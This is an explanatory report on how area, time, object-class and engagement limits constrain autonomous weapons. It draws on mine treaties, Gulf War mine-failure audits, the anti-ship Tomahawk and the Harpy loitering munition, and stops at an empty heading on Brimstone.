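# Setting limits on autonomous systems before activation: area, time, object class and what they cannot guarantee

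## What is fixed before an autonomous system is activated

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. Because nobody picks the individual targets, the people who use such a weapon exercise most of their control beforehand, by deciding where it may act, for how long, and against what kind of object. A company may similarly confine its driverless taxis to certain streets and hours. Such limits reduce the number of situations a machine encounters and may get wrong, but they don't improve its performance in the situations it still encounters.

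Suppose a commander expects enemy tanks to move through a valley at night. The commander draws a box on the map, eight kilometres by five, around the stretch of road the tanks will probably use, and sets the search to end at 03:00. The commander picks "tank" from a menu of target types, then launches four loitering munitions, weapons that fly over an area looking for a target and destroy themselves in striking it. The munitions can then strike without further human action. The commander does not know whether they will hit a vehicle, which one, exactly when, or who will be standing next to it.

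### The settings

Activation is the moment after which the system needs no further human act to select and engage a target. This definition follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which assists victims of armed conflict and promotes the law governing it. The ICRC holds that commanders must have judged by then whether each possible strike would be lawful.

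The commander's box is the area limit, the boundary within which the system may search or act. The 03:00 cut-off is the time limit, after which the system must stop, return or disable itself. Neither has to match the vehicle's physical range or endurance. Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, pointed out in its 2019 paper *Target Profiles* that the relevant area and period are those in which the weapon is sensing and ready to strike. If a munition flew forty kilometres to the valley with those functions switched off, only the box would count as the relevant area.

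"Tank" is the object class, the kind of thing the system is allowed to engage. The system represents this class with a target profile, which is a pattern of sensor data such as a heat shape, a radar signal, a sound or a weight. A match with the profile triggers a strike. The last setting is the engagement cap, the largest number of strikes the system may make before a person must act again. Here it is four, because each munition can strike only once. A gun turret with a full magazine has no such natural limit, so someone has to choose one.

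Article 36 separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply it to a "what". An artillery officer picks a place and time where the target should be, though the intelligence may be wrong. Unlike an artillery shell, a loitering munition needs a model of its target, such as a tank, because where and when it strikes depends on what its sensors detect.

The boundary is less clear when a commander selects a group of targets. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if it engages targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks qualifies as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in an online journal of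 law and security policy, tests this with a hypothetical. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one within the same area. The swarm's software might compare sensor data with a tank profile whether it is attacking the formation or searching for scattered tanks, but in the search the commander knows less about the objects that will match.

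### Who decides, and what can still change

The commander in the valley makes the last few choices in a long series. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, uses a sequence of phases from a United Nations expert group, running from the first technical study to the assessment after use. The table condenses the phases up to activation and draws on the US directive for the approvals.

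| Stage | Who decides | What they fix | What can change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers, and the officials who write the requirements | Sensors, library of target profiles, ability to accept area and time limits, fail-safe mechanisms | Software and profiles, by update; sensors, by refitting |
| Testing and legal review | Test agencies and military lawyers | The conditions and targets for which there is evidence of acceptable performance | The scope of use, after further tests or review |
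| Approval for fielding | Senior defence officials | The missions, environments and target sets open to commanders | All of these, though a substantial change needs fresh approval |
| Mission planning | Commander and staff | Area, time, object class, engagement cap, places to avoid | Everything, until launch |
| Activation | Commander or operator | The start of autonomous operation | Only what a live link permits, such as a veto or an abort |

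Planners can choose only from the options designers built into the system. In the scheme Boulanin and colleagues set out, designers limit the types of target and make it possible to set an area and a duration, but the actual values are set at deployment. If the weapon carries only a radar receiver, the commander's staff cannot set it to search for a tank whose radios and radar are off.

In the United States, an autonomous weapon outside certain exempt categories needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three at both stages. The Department of Defense requires new approval if the algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Moving the operating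 area from desert to city might well require new approval, though moving it to the next valley normally would not.

Article 36 also sees little difficulty in changing a target profile between missions, provided that reviewers have approved the new profile for that system and the commander understands it. If the profile changes during a mission, the weapon is no longer the one the commander assessed before launch, and Article 36 suggests that states could prohibit such changes outright. The ICRC has the same concern about machine learning that continues after an attack has begun.

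### From "enemy tanks" to a sensor reading

Designers must use something a sensor can measure as a proxy for a policy term such as "enemy tank", because no sensor can measure the term directly. The proxy never covers exactly the same objects as the term.

An anti-personnel mine, the crudest case, is meant to injure enemy soldiers, but Article 36 gives a common profile for one as "weight greater than 10kg", which the mine detects when a spring compresses. Soldiers fit that profile, but so do farmers, children, cattle and cars. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kilograms. That profile is narrower because fewer things weigh that much, but it still includes a school bus.

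Suppose the munitions over the valley detect tanks by the heat of a large engine. A delivery lorry labouring up the hill may fit this profile although it falls outside the policy. This would be a false match, in which the system classifies an object outside the permitted class as one inside it. A tank whose crew switched off the engine at dusk falls inside the policy, but the munitions miss it because the engine is cold. The profile also has no equivalent for the word "enemy", since engine heat does not show whose tank it is or whether its crew is trying to surrender.

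Designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A very narrow profile misses real targets whose sensor data do not match it closely enough, while a crude one matches more unintended objects and needs tighter control over where and when people use it. Some profiles match nearly all the intended targets and little else, as in Article 36's example of a weapon that recognises the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships. Boulanin and colleagues, by contrast, see high risk where the target is hard to specify in technical terms or its legal protection changes with behaviour. A pickup truck, for example, is usually a civilian vehicle but can serve as a gun platform, and its shape is the same in both uses.

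Commanders can work around a gap they know about, so what testers look for matters a great deal. In an example from Article 36, testers try a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles, it finds them, and the manual then tells commanders that it targets armoured vehicles. The test results would be accurate, but a commander who relied on the manual would have no warning that the weapon might also strike lorries. Image recognition based on machine learning makes testing harder, because even the developers may not know which features trigger a match, and an object that produces a false match need not look anything like a tank to a person.

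One proposed remedy is a second profile, for things the weapon must not hit. The weapon would hold its fire if it detected a red cross on a vehicle, for example. Article 36 is mostly sceptical, for reasons that seem sound. An ambulance with mud over its markings would not match the protective profile. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but this arrangement would leave civilians to make themselves recognisable to a machine. Commanders might also come to accept launches into poorly known areas because they expect the weapon to avoid protected people and objects. Article 36 is less sceptical of narrow uses, such as a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. Planners can also put mapped schools and hospitals on a no-strike list, which requires accurate maps and navigation but doesn't require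 the weapon to recognise the buildings.

### Three ways to enforce a limit

Some limits are built into the weapon. When a timer runs out or the weapon leaves its permitted area, a fail-safe mechanism makes it stop, fly home or destroy itself. This works without human supervision or a radio link. But it relies on the weapon's own clock, navigation and software, so the same fault that makes the weapon malfunction can also disable the safeguard.

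Other limits exist only in orders, training and fences. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can reportedly find and track targets and carry out a whole mission alone. But an operator must make the final call on each engagement, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security. That restraint comes partly from the system's design and partly from operating procedure, which a commander can change much faster than an engineer can change the design. Some homing missiles depend even more clearly on procedure, because the operator launches them so that only the chosen target should be in view when the seeker switches on.

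The remaining safeguard is a person who watches and can intervene. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) classifies systems by that person's place in the "loop". With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for input before continuing. With a human on the loop, it proceeds alone, but a supervisor can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it proceeds and nobody can intervene. The paper uses a toaster and a landmine, both out-of-the-loop devices with simple mechanical switches, to show that the label means little unless one knows what task the machine is doing.

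Supervision is weaker than it sounds. Boulanin and colleagues review research showing that people monitor automated systems badly: their attention drifts, and they tend to check less as the system earns their trust. A supervisor who approves whatever the machine proposes is in the loop in name only. Delay matters too, since a command can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes to reach the weapon. The study also reports a staffing formula from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

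$$N_h = N_v + N_p + 1$$

$N_h$ is the number of people needed, including one safety officer, $N_v$ is the number of vehicles, and $N_p$ is the number of payloads they carry. The four munitions over the valley would need nine people, counting each warhead as a payload. An army that buys autonomous weapons to reduce its need for operators is unlikely to provide that many.

### What can go wrong inside the limits

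A system can stay within its permitted area and time limit and still cause an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. The Department of Defense lists many causes of failure, including operator mistakes, jamming, decoys, coding errors and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

New conditions are situations that the designers or planners did not anticipate, such as a refugee column on a road that was empty at launch. Sensor error means that the measurement is wrong or too poor to use, because of dust, glare or a worn component. A software fault means that the program mishandles a good measurement. An enemy can deliberately cause or exploit any of these, which is one reason the ICRC regards these systems as inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. The lorry on the hill involves neither sensor error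 nor a software fault, because its engine is hot, the sensor reads it correctly, and the program runs as written.

### Practice as of October 2025

In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC reported that militaries generally use autonomous weapons only against objects such as incoming missiles, military radars and warships. Lawyers call these military objectives by nature because they are military in themselves, however they are being used at the time. Most of the systems operate only where there are no civilians, or behind barriers that keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place. Human operators supervise almost all of the systems in real time and can intervene.

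The ICRC gives no counts for this pattern. For supervised defensive systems, it cites Scharre and Horowitz, who had found them in at least 30 countries a decade earlier. Boulanin and colleagues gave much the same account in 2020, so the broad pattern is probably right, but it may not last. The ICRC sees militaries investing in swarms, AI for targeting and "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions, and expects this to erode the existing limits.

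Mines remain the exception among autonomous weapons, because armies have used them with far less restraint than the others. A mine fits the definition of an autonomous weapon: its sensor is a spring, and its target profile is the weight that sets it off. Nobody can supervise a mine once it is in the ground, so armies put up fences and warning signs instead. These protected civilians so poorly that in 1997 a group of states agreed to a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

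## Mines that switch themselves off

By 1997 governments had spent ninety years trying to make mines acceptable by limiting in advance where they could be laid and how long they could stay live. They started with contact mines at sea, which drift or are anchored by cable and explode when a hull touches them. After the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, leftover mines kept sinking neutral ships, and in 1907 a peace conference at The Hague adopted a convention on contact mines.

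Hague Convention VIII, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, requires an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine may stay live, but it must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. The first rule sets a time limit, and the second works as an area limit because the mine may function only where it was anchored.

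The object class was harder to limit, because a contact mine reacts the same way to a warship and a grain ship. The convention's drafters instead restricted the purpose for which mines could be laid. They banned laying them off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". The word "sole" leaves a large loophole, because a navy could always claim a second purpose, such as stopping a warship that might use the same port.

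The remaining duties were weak, requiring navies only to "do their utmost" to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. States whose mines could not yet meet the rules had to convert them as soon as possible, with no deadline. The convention also applied only if every state in the war had joined it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, that condition has not strictly been met in any war since. The treaty has still influenced customary law on sea mines, though its text doesn't cover modern mines that react to a ship without touching it.

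### A fence or a timer

The main rules that restrict land mines without banning them are in the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. For anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, the protocol offers a choice between limiting the area and limiting the time.

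An army that chooses the area limit may use mines that stay live indefinitely. It must put them inside a marked perimeter monitored by soldiers and keep civilians out with a fence or other barrier. The annex sets a minimum size for the warning signs. Before leaving, the army must clear the mines or hand the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties.

These duties lapse if enemy action forces the army out. The exception is hard to avoid because an army cannot guard a fence behind enemy lines, but a retreating army is also the most likely to leave live mines behind. The force that takes the ground must then maintain or rebuild the protections, but only "to the maximum extent feasible".

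Outside such a perimeter, anti-personnel mines need two mechanisms. A self-destruction mechanism blows the mine up at a set time. If that fails, self-deactivation leaves the mine inert once an essential component, usually the battery, runs down permanently. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or rockets must always have both mechanisms, while scattered anti-vehicle mines need them only "to the extent feasible".

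The protocol's Technical Annex sets the required performance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days. Let $p_s$ be the share that fails to self-destruct, and $p_d$ the share of those failures that the back-up also fails to disable by day 120. The two requirements are then:

$$p_s \le 0.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_s \times p_d \le 0.001$$

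Of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may still be on the ground after 30 days, and all of them may be live. By day 120, at most 10 may still work. To meet that limit, the back-up can fail on at most 1% of the mines that did not self-destruct if there are 1,000 of them, or 10% if there are 100.

So a field of mines has no single moment at which it becomes safe. In the worst case the rules permit, a tenth of the mines stay dangerous for up to three months after the nominal end. Even on day 120, the field may contain 990 dead mines that are still full of explosive, and a farmer cannot tell them from the 10 live ones. The standard also covers only activated mines, so it doesn't count those that landed without arming. It governs how manufacturers design and build the mines but doesn't account for the ground they land on.

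### What a contractor found in Kuwait

The best public wartime test of these timers comes from the 1991 Gulf War. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, compares the reliability the Pentagon claimed with what clearance workers later found.

American forces reported using 117,634 scatterable mines, all with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. All but 864 were Gators, which aircraft drop in cluster bombs. According to an Army field manual that GAO quotes, each mine tests its own circuits after landing, and about 0.5% fail the test and destroy themselves at once. The rest stay active until something sets them off or they self-destruct at between 80% and 100% of the set time, so the first mines on a four-hour timer explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes. If a mine doesn't explode, its battery should die within 120 days.

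The Department of Defense put the self-destruct failure rate at one in 10,000. At that rate, the whole war should have produced about 12 failures. Conventional Munitions Systems, a contractor that Kuwait hired to clear one of seven battlefield sectors, reported finding 1,977 American scatterable mines that had not destroyed themselves.

The Department of Defense objected that the contractor, CMS, had misidentified ordnance, and one of CMS's counts supports the objection. CMS reported finding 746 RAAM artillery-fired anti-tank mines, but American forces had recorded firing only 432. The count for ADAM, the artillery-fired anti-personnel type, also looks odd. CMS reported 185 of a recorded 432, which would mean that at least 43% had failed. Either CMS mislabelled some of these mines or the Marines fired more than they recorded, and GAO warns that the war's records are incomplete.

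Even without both artillery types, the count includes 1,046 Gators out of 116,770 dropped, or 0.9%, about ninety times the claimed failure rate. This count covers only one sector, though aircraft had also scattered Gators over suspected missile sites in Iraq. Kuwait paid CMS by the area it cleared, so the company had no reason to inflate its count. The Pentagon's project manager for mines visited the operation and judged its methods and records thorough. The Pentagon never produced competing figures.

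The count does not show how many of the 1,977 mines were still live. Some had probably never armed. In Gator tests, 3% of the anti-tank mines and 5% of the anti-personnel mines that survived the landing failed to arm, which could by itself account for 0.9%. Others may have had dead batteries. The clearance teams treated them all as dangerous, and some workers believed they had heard Gators go off by themselves more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. The Kuwait figures strongly suggest that many more mines stayed on the ground than the Pentagon's rate implied, but they are weak evidence about whether the mines met the protocol's limit of one in a thousand.

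| Source | What the figure counts | Per 10,000 mines |
|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II | Most that may fail to self-destruct within 30 days | 1,000 |
| Amended Protocol II | Most that may still function after 120 days | 10 |
| Pentagon claim, in GAO | Mines that fail to self-destruct | 1 |
| Army field manual, in GAO | Mines that fail to self-destruct as intended | 200 to 500 |
| CMS count, in GAO | Gators found in one Kuwaiti sector, as a share of all Gators dropped | about 90 |

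In its own manual, the Army told soldiers to expect 2% to 5% of mines to fail, hundreds of times the official rate. The manual's figure seems better for planning. The protocol's 30-day limit is loose enough that mines failing at that rate would still comply.

The Pentagon had evidence for its claims. Over 14 years, testers laid almost 67,000 of these mines at a proving ground and found none live afterwards. That result gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 22,000 would stay live under the same conditions. Conditions in Kuwait may have been different. According to the field manuals, the mines are less reliable on sand, snow, slopes, vegetation and hard surfaces, and the Marines found that blowing sand buried some mines and uncovered others. The testers also counted only live mines, whereas CMS counted everything that remained, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

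Other tests had worse results. In one, 66 of 564 mines from a dispenser called the Volcano failed in some way. Most of the failures GAO describes were mines that had not armed, and only one was a dud that could still explode. The Army also found dud rates above 7% for RAAM mines with short timers and above 10% for those with long ones.

A working timer is also of little use to people who don't know about it. The Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without recording or reporting them, according to an Army review, and American ground units later found themselves driving through the minefields. Bomb disposal teams knew about the timers but allowed for error. Their procedure was to wait 22 days before approaching Gators, about one and a half times the longest timer setting of 15 days.

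### Why most states chose a ban

States negotiated the fence-or-timer rules by consensus, so the countries that most wanted to keep mines could block anything stricter. The rules left long-lived mines legal behind fences and let governments postpone the timer requirement for existing stocks until as late as December 2007, nine years after the protocol took effect. Global Rift's article *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how campaigners and a group of small and middle powers gave up on those negotiations. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months and sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it.

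Members of the Ottawa Treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances, even if the mines have timers. The main argument for banning mines with timers too is that a timer doesn't affect whom the mine hits. Amnesty International USA calls self-destructing mines "equally indiscriminate", because the victim still sets them off. A timer set for four hours doesn't protect a child who steps on the mine in the second hour. A practical argument is that, under a total ban, an anti-personnel mine found by an inspector is a violation, and nobody has to argue about failure rates.

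The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by its trigger, so a munition that a soldier fires by remote control at a person he can see isn't one, even if the explosive is identical. The US Army was at one point developing an operator-fired replacement for its older mines so that the weapon would comply with Ottawa. According to GAO, the Army also wanted an optional mode in which the target would set off the charge, which would have broken the treaty. Anti-vehicle mines also remain legal for treaty members.

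States that defend self-destructing mines reply that the humanitarian disaster came from mines that stayed active after the wars ended, and that timers fix this. In *Landmine Policy*, a 2020 statement for the Pentagon, Vic Mercado argued that an outnumbered army needs to deny ground to the enemy temporarily, and that giving up the ability to do so would lead to American deaths. The accompanying answers give the chance of an American mine staying active past its set period as 6 in a million. Mines also need fewer soldiers than other ways of holding ground.

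Defenders of these mines are right that duration matters. A minefield that lasts four hours in an empty desert is very different from one that lasts forty years in farmland, and a rule that treats them alike gives up some military benefit, though how much is less clear. GAO asked the services for any evidence that the 117,634 mines had killed an Iraqi soldier, destroyed a vehicle or slowed a unit, and received none. The missing records don't prove that the mines had no effect, but they also don't support the claim that the mines were necessary.

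Much of the disagreement is about what a commander can know about the ground during the active period. A patrol or a drone may be able to establish that no civilians are near over four hours, but people come back to their houses and fields over 30 days, which the protocol treats as an acceptable lifetime. The argument for timers therefore weakens as the setting gets longer, even if every timer works.

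### Withdrawals and the American reversal

Since 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Ottawa mine ban treaty in response to Russia's war in Ukraine. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, and 162 members remain, according to Global Rift. Ukraine declared its membership suspended for the duration of the war. The other members rejected this because the treaty doesn't allow suspension and doesn't let a country withdraw while it is at war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

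Finland plans to acquire a million landmines, according to Overton (2026). The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty are still parties to Amended Protocol II, which had 107 parties in the United Nations treaty register in mid-2025. They can again choose between fencing their minefields and using mines with timers. A government that wants a permanent barrier along a border has a reason to choose the fence, because mines with timers stop working within months. It could also keep mines with timers in storage and lay them only when an attack looks likely.

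The United States never joined the ban, and its policy has reversed with each change of president since 2014. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* describes the earlier changes. Barack Obama confined anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula, Donald Trump allowed self-destructing ones elsewhere, and Joe Biden restored Obama's limit. On 2 December 2025 the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, reversed the policy again in a memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth.

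The interim policy attached to the memo permits only mines that self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them. This applies to mines laid by hand as well as scattered ones, which is stricter than the protocol. But the policy sets no geographic limits, and it lets combatant commanders approve use themselves and notify the secretary afterwards. The main restriction on American anti-personnel mines is now how long they stay active, rather than where they can be used, as it was under Obama and Biden. Restrictions on place now depend on the rules of engagement for each operation. Hegseth ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, and the interim rules apply until he signs one.

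The reliability of the timers therefore matters more now. The memo instructs the services to keep checking it in their stockpiles but sets no maximum failure rate of its own. The Army is also testing an autonomous version of the Volcano, the dispenser in the test with 66 failures. Sampson (2026), in *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*, reports that the existing version can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres (about 13 hectares). If all 960 were anti-personnel mines that armed and performed exactly at the protocol's limits, 96 would remain after 30 days and about one would still work after 120 days.

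Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020. Global Rift, citing the same year's *Landmine Monitor*, reports that at least 84% were civilians. These figures combine all kinds of mines with other explosives, so they can't show whether timers save lives.

### The cluster munition exemption

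In the same sector of Kuwait, CMS also reported 117,845 unexploded American submunitions of other kinds, about sixty for every mine. Submunitions are the small bombs that a cluster munition releases over an area. Most are supposed to explode on impact, and the ones that don't can behave much like mines.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, bans these weapons for its members but leaves a gap for a small group of sensor-fused ones. A sensor-fused submunition searches the ground beneath it as it falls and fires at an object that matches its target profile. To fall outside the ban, a munition must meet five conditions together:

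- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions against armoured vehicles, easily meets the criteria. The American CBU-105 bomb does not, because it releases forty warheads. Those warheads also search for vehicles and have self-destruct features, but even better sensors would not make up for their number.

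This is the closest that a treaty in force comes to combining the settings for an autonomous weapon, and people drafting rules for such weapons have taken an interest in it. The limit of nine submunitions caps engagements per shell, but a battery can fire as many shells as it has. The convention requires the two timers but doesn't set a failure rate for either, so it is vaguer on this point than Amended Protocol II. The limit on object class is weaker still, because the submunition must be designed to find "a single target object", but the convention doesn't specify that the object be a tank, or how often the sensor may mistake a lorry for one.

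## Missiles and loitering munitions that search a set area

A sensor-fused submunition searches only the small patch of ground below it, so the gunners need to know roughly where the tanks are. A weapon with wings and an engine can search hundreds of square kilometres, and the people who launch it may know much less about what it will find. The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s searched because ships kept moving after the last report of their position. Israel's Harpy loitering munition searches because its operators may have no particular target in mind. Britain's Brimstone missile searches so that one aircraft can attack several armoured vehicles in a single pass.

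### A target that moves during the delay

The Navy wanted the anti-ship Tomahawk to sink Soviet warships far beyond the horizon. It entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to a history of the missile from the U.S. Naval Institute. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*, a post on a naval history blog, gives the distance it could fly as about 450 nautical miles. The missile had to fly a search pattern at the end, which cut its effective range to about 250. (A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres, and a knot is one nautical mile per hour.)

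Nothing on the launching ship could find a target at that distance or correct the missile's course after launch. The Soviet navy used aircraft to spot targets and send updates to its missiles, but American submarine doctrine ruled this out. The US Navy instead combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders into a picture of all the traffic on the ocean, then relayed it to the launching ship. Reports from many of these sources came only occasionally, so between reports the system estimated each ship's position from its last known course and speed.

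In the early 1970s the information typically took several hours to arrive. By the time the missile was in service, the delay was usually less than an hour. Even that matters a great deal with a fast ship. If a ship can travel at $v$ knots and the report is $t$ hours old, the ship may be anywhere in a circle of area

$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

For a ship at 30 knots, this gives:

| Age of the report | Farthest the ship can have gone (nautical miles) | Area that may contain it (square nautical miles) |
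|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15 | 707 |
| 1 hour | 30 | 2,827 |
| 90 minutes | 45 | 6,362 |
| 3 hours | 90 | 25,447 |

Doubling the delay quadruples the area. The missile's flight adds to the delay. The Tomahawk flew at about three-quarters of the speed of sound and needed roughly half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles, so a report that was an hour old at launch was about 90 minutes old when the missile arrived.

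The circle is a worst case, since a ship that holds its course will be close to its estimated position. But a captain who suspects someone is tracking the ship has good reason to turn. The formula also assumes the original report was exact, and any error in it widens the circle.

Before launch, the ship's weapons control system selected a search pattern to suit this uncertainty and computed a probability of success. Hatch, Luber and Walker describe this in *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory* (1992), a history of the Johns Hopkins laboratory that helped develop the missile. The crew fired the missile in the general direction of the target. Some distance short of the expected position, it began to weave from side to side, according to the online missile directory entry *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. It searched for enemy radar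 signals and used its own radar to lock on to a ship. A missile that found no target could not return, so it presumably fell into the sea when its fuel ran out.

### Neutral ships in the same water

A larger search area also contains more ships that have nothing to do with the war. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one merchant ship for every 200 square nautical miles. The half-hour circle would contain three or four of them, the one-hour circle 14, and the 90-minute circle 32. The missile's radar would detect a tanker at least as easily as a destroyer, because a radar echo depends on a ship's size and shape, not its flag.

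The Navy had two main ways to protect these ships. Planners could use the traffic picture to choose a flight path on which the missile was likely to detect the target but not the merchant ships around it. They also relied on a receiver that detected radar signals typical of the intended target. Naval Gazing mentions reports that the receiver could recognise only the height-finding radar on the two Soviet *Moskva*-class helicopter carriers. The receiver could not identify a ship with its radars off, although warships tend to switch them on when they detect incoming missiles.

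According to Air University's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, the Navy first demonstrated Project Outlaw Shark in January 1977, and the trials suggested that long-range targeting could work. Crews simulated launches in the Mediterranean from a surface ship and a submarine, with a ground station in Naples. But *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reported that the Navy's own review of tests and exercises in 1978 had found its ability to detect, classify and target ships over the horizon "seriously limited". Identifying ships was one of the weakest parts. The testing also lacked specific criteria for success, and its results depended heavily on the scenario.

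Naval Gazing gives the results of one simulation from the 1980s, in which the Navy wanted 90% of the missiles to hit their original target:

| Result | Missiles | Share of the 139 fired |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the intended ship | 17 | 12% |
| Hit another enemy ship | 53 | 38% |
| Hit a neutral ship | 8 | 6% |
| Hit none of these | 61 | 44% |

The missile did very badly if the task was to sink a chosen ship. It did much better if the task was to hit any enemy warship, which half of the missiles did. But about one in ten of the missiles that hit a ship hit a neutral one. The blog doesn't describe the scenario, and GAO criticized the earlier tests, so there is reason not to treat one in ten as a general rate. The share could have been much higher in a busier shipping lane.

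Supporters argued that the missile would still have disrupted the Soviet navy, because captains would have had to expect an attack at any time from an enemy they could not see. The U.S. Navy retired the anti-ship version in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended, and converted the missiles to attack targets on land. The first Tomahawk launched in combat, in January 1991, was a land-attack version. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes the anti-ship version's short life to the difficulty of identifying ships at several hundred miles and to the distance a fast ship could travel while the missile was in flight.

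The targeting system proved more useful than the missile. During the Gulf War, the coalition enforced its blockade of Iraq by using the same picture of shipping traffic to direct ships and aircraft to suspicious vessels. A boarding party could then inspect the cargo, so an error in the picture usually meant a wasted trip, while the same error in a missile's targeting data could have sunk a merchant ship.

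Engineers later reduced the delay. C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015) reported that in January 2015 a newer Tomahawk hit a moving ship after a surveillance aircraft sent it fresh target information during the flight. If a ship at 30 knots was last seen one minute ago, it must be within half a nautical mile of that position, an area of less than one square nautical mile. This method works only while the aircraft can see the target and the radio link works.

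### Harpy and a class defined by one signal

Harpy is an expendable aircraft with a warhead, built by Israel Aerospace Industries to destroy air-defence radars. It flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any radar whose signal meets its criteria. Scharre and Horowitz class it as a weapon that people can neither monitor nor stop once it starts searching. In 2015 they considered it the only loitering munition of this kind in operation. They list Turkey, South Korea, India and China as buyers, and mention an allegation that China copied it.

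Operators choose the area and the radar signals before launch, and the fuel supply limits the flight time. With a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, Harpy can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. A newer model, Harpy NG, can stay up for up to nine hours, according to a passage by Shelby Smith that Jensen (2020) quotes in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. Smith thought the fixed limits on its range might be a model for keeping some control over autonomous weapons without a person watching them.

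Harpy identifies the object class "enemy radar" by a radio signal with certain characteristics. This is a good target profile in some respects, because types of radar differ in frequency and pulse pattern, and few civilian objects emit anything like an air-defence radar. Harpy could therefore have a much lower false-match rate than a weapon that looks for hot engines, at least until an enemy sets up decoy transmitters.

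A matching signal is evidence that a certain type of transmitter is switched on and lies in a certain direction, but it doesn't show who is nearby. The signal would be the same whether the radar stood alone in a desert or in a schoolyard, so the munition would dive in either case. Only the commander can allow for the difference, by choosing an area where no radar is likely to be near civilians. That judgment has to hold for the whole flight, since a mobile radar might move into a village in the sixth hour.

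The signal also doesn't show whose radar it is. Opposing armies may have bought the same model, and a neutral country across the border may own it too. An area limit can exclude the neutral country's radars if the border is far enough away and the munition navigates correctly. Friendly and hostile radars of the same type could still be inside the area, and the limit can't distinguish between them, so the attacking army would have to keep its own switched off or outside the area.

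A radar also leaves the class as soon as its crew switches it off, even though it is still an enemy radar. This may be a partial success for the attacker, because a silent radar can't direct missiles at aircraft. A crew that knew a Harpy NG was overhead might have to stay silent for up to nine hours. A more serious problem is that the signal still matches if the crew has surrendered or fled and left the transmitter running.

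Lawyers disagree about how the duty to verify that a target is a military objective applies to such a weapon. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) argues that the duty concerns the actual object under attack, so nobody can fulfil it completely at activation, when that object is still unknown. Sari reads the ICRC's position as requiring the operator to complete the verification before launch. Jensen argues that the law requires a particular analysis but doesn't require a human to do it, and that future weapons may do it as well as people. Harpy is a weak example for Jensen's argument because it only compares a signal with a list, which is a small part of the analysis. The commander would have to do the rest before launch, using information about the area.

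More is publicly known about who bought Harpy than about what it has hit. Sari includes it in a group of automated weapons that armed forces have so far used mainly against military objectives by nature, in places with few civilians, but this describes the group as a whole and does not document Harpy strikes. Harpy cannot be recovered, so if it finds no radar it must still come down somewhere. As with the mines in Kuwait, people on the ground need to know whether the warhead destroys itself before it lands.

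### Brimstone and the kill box

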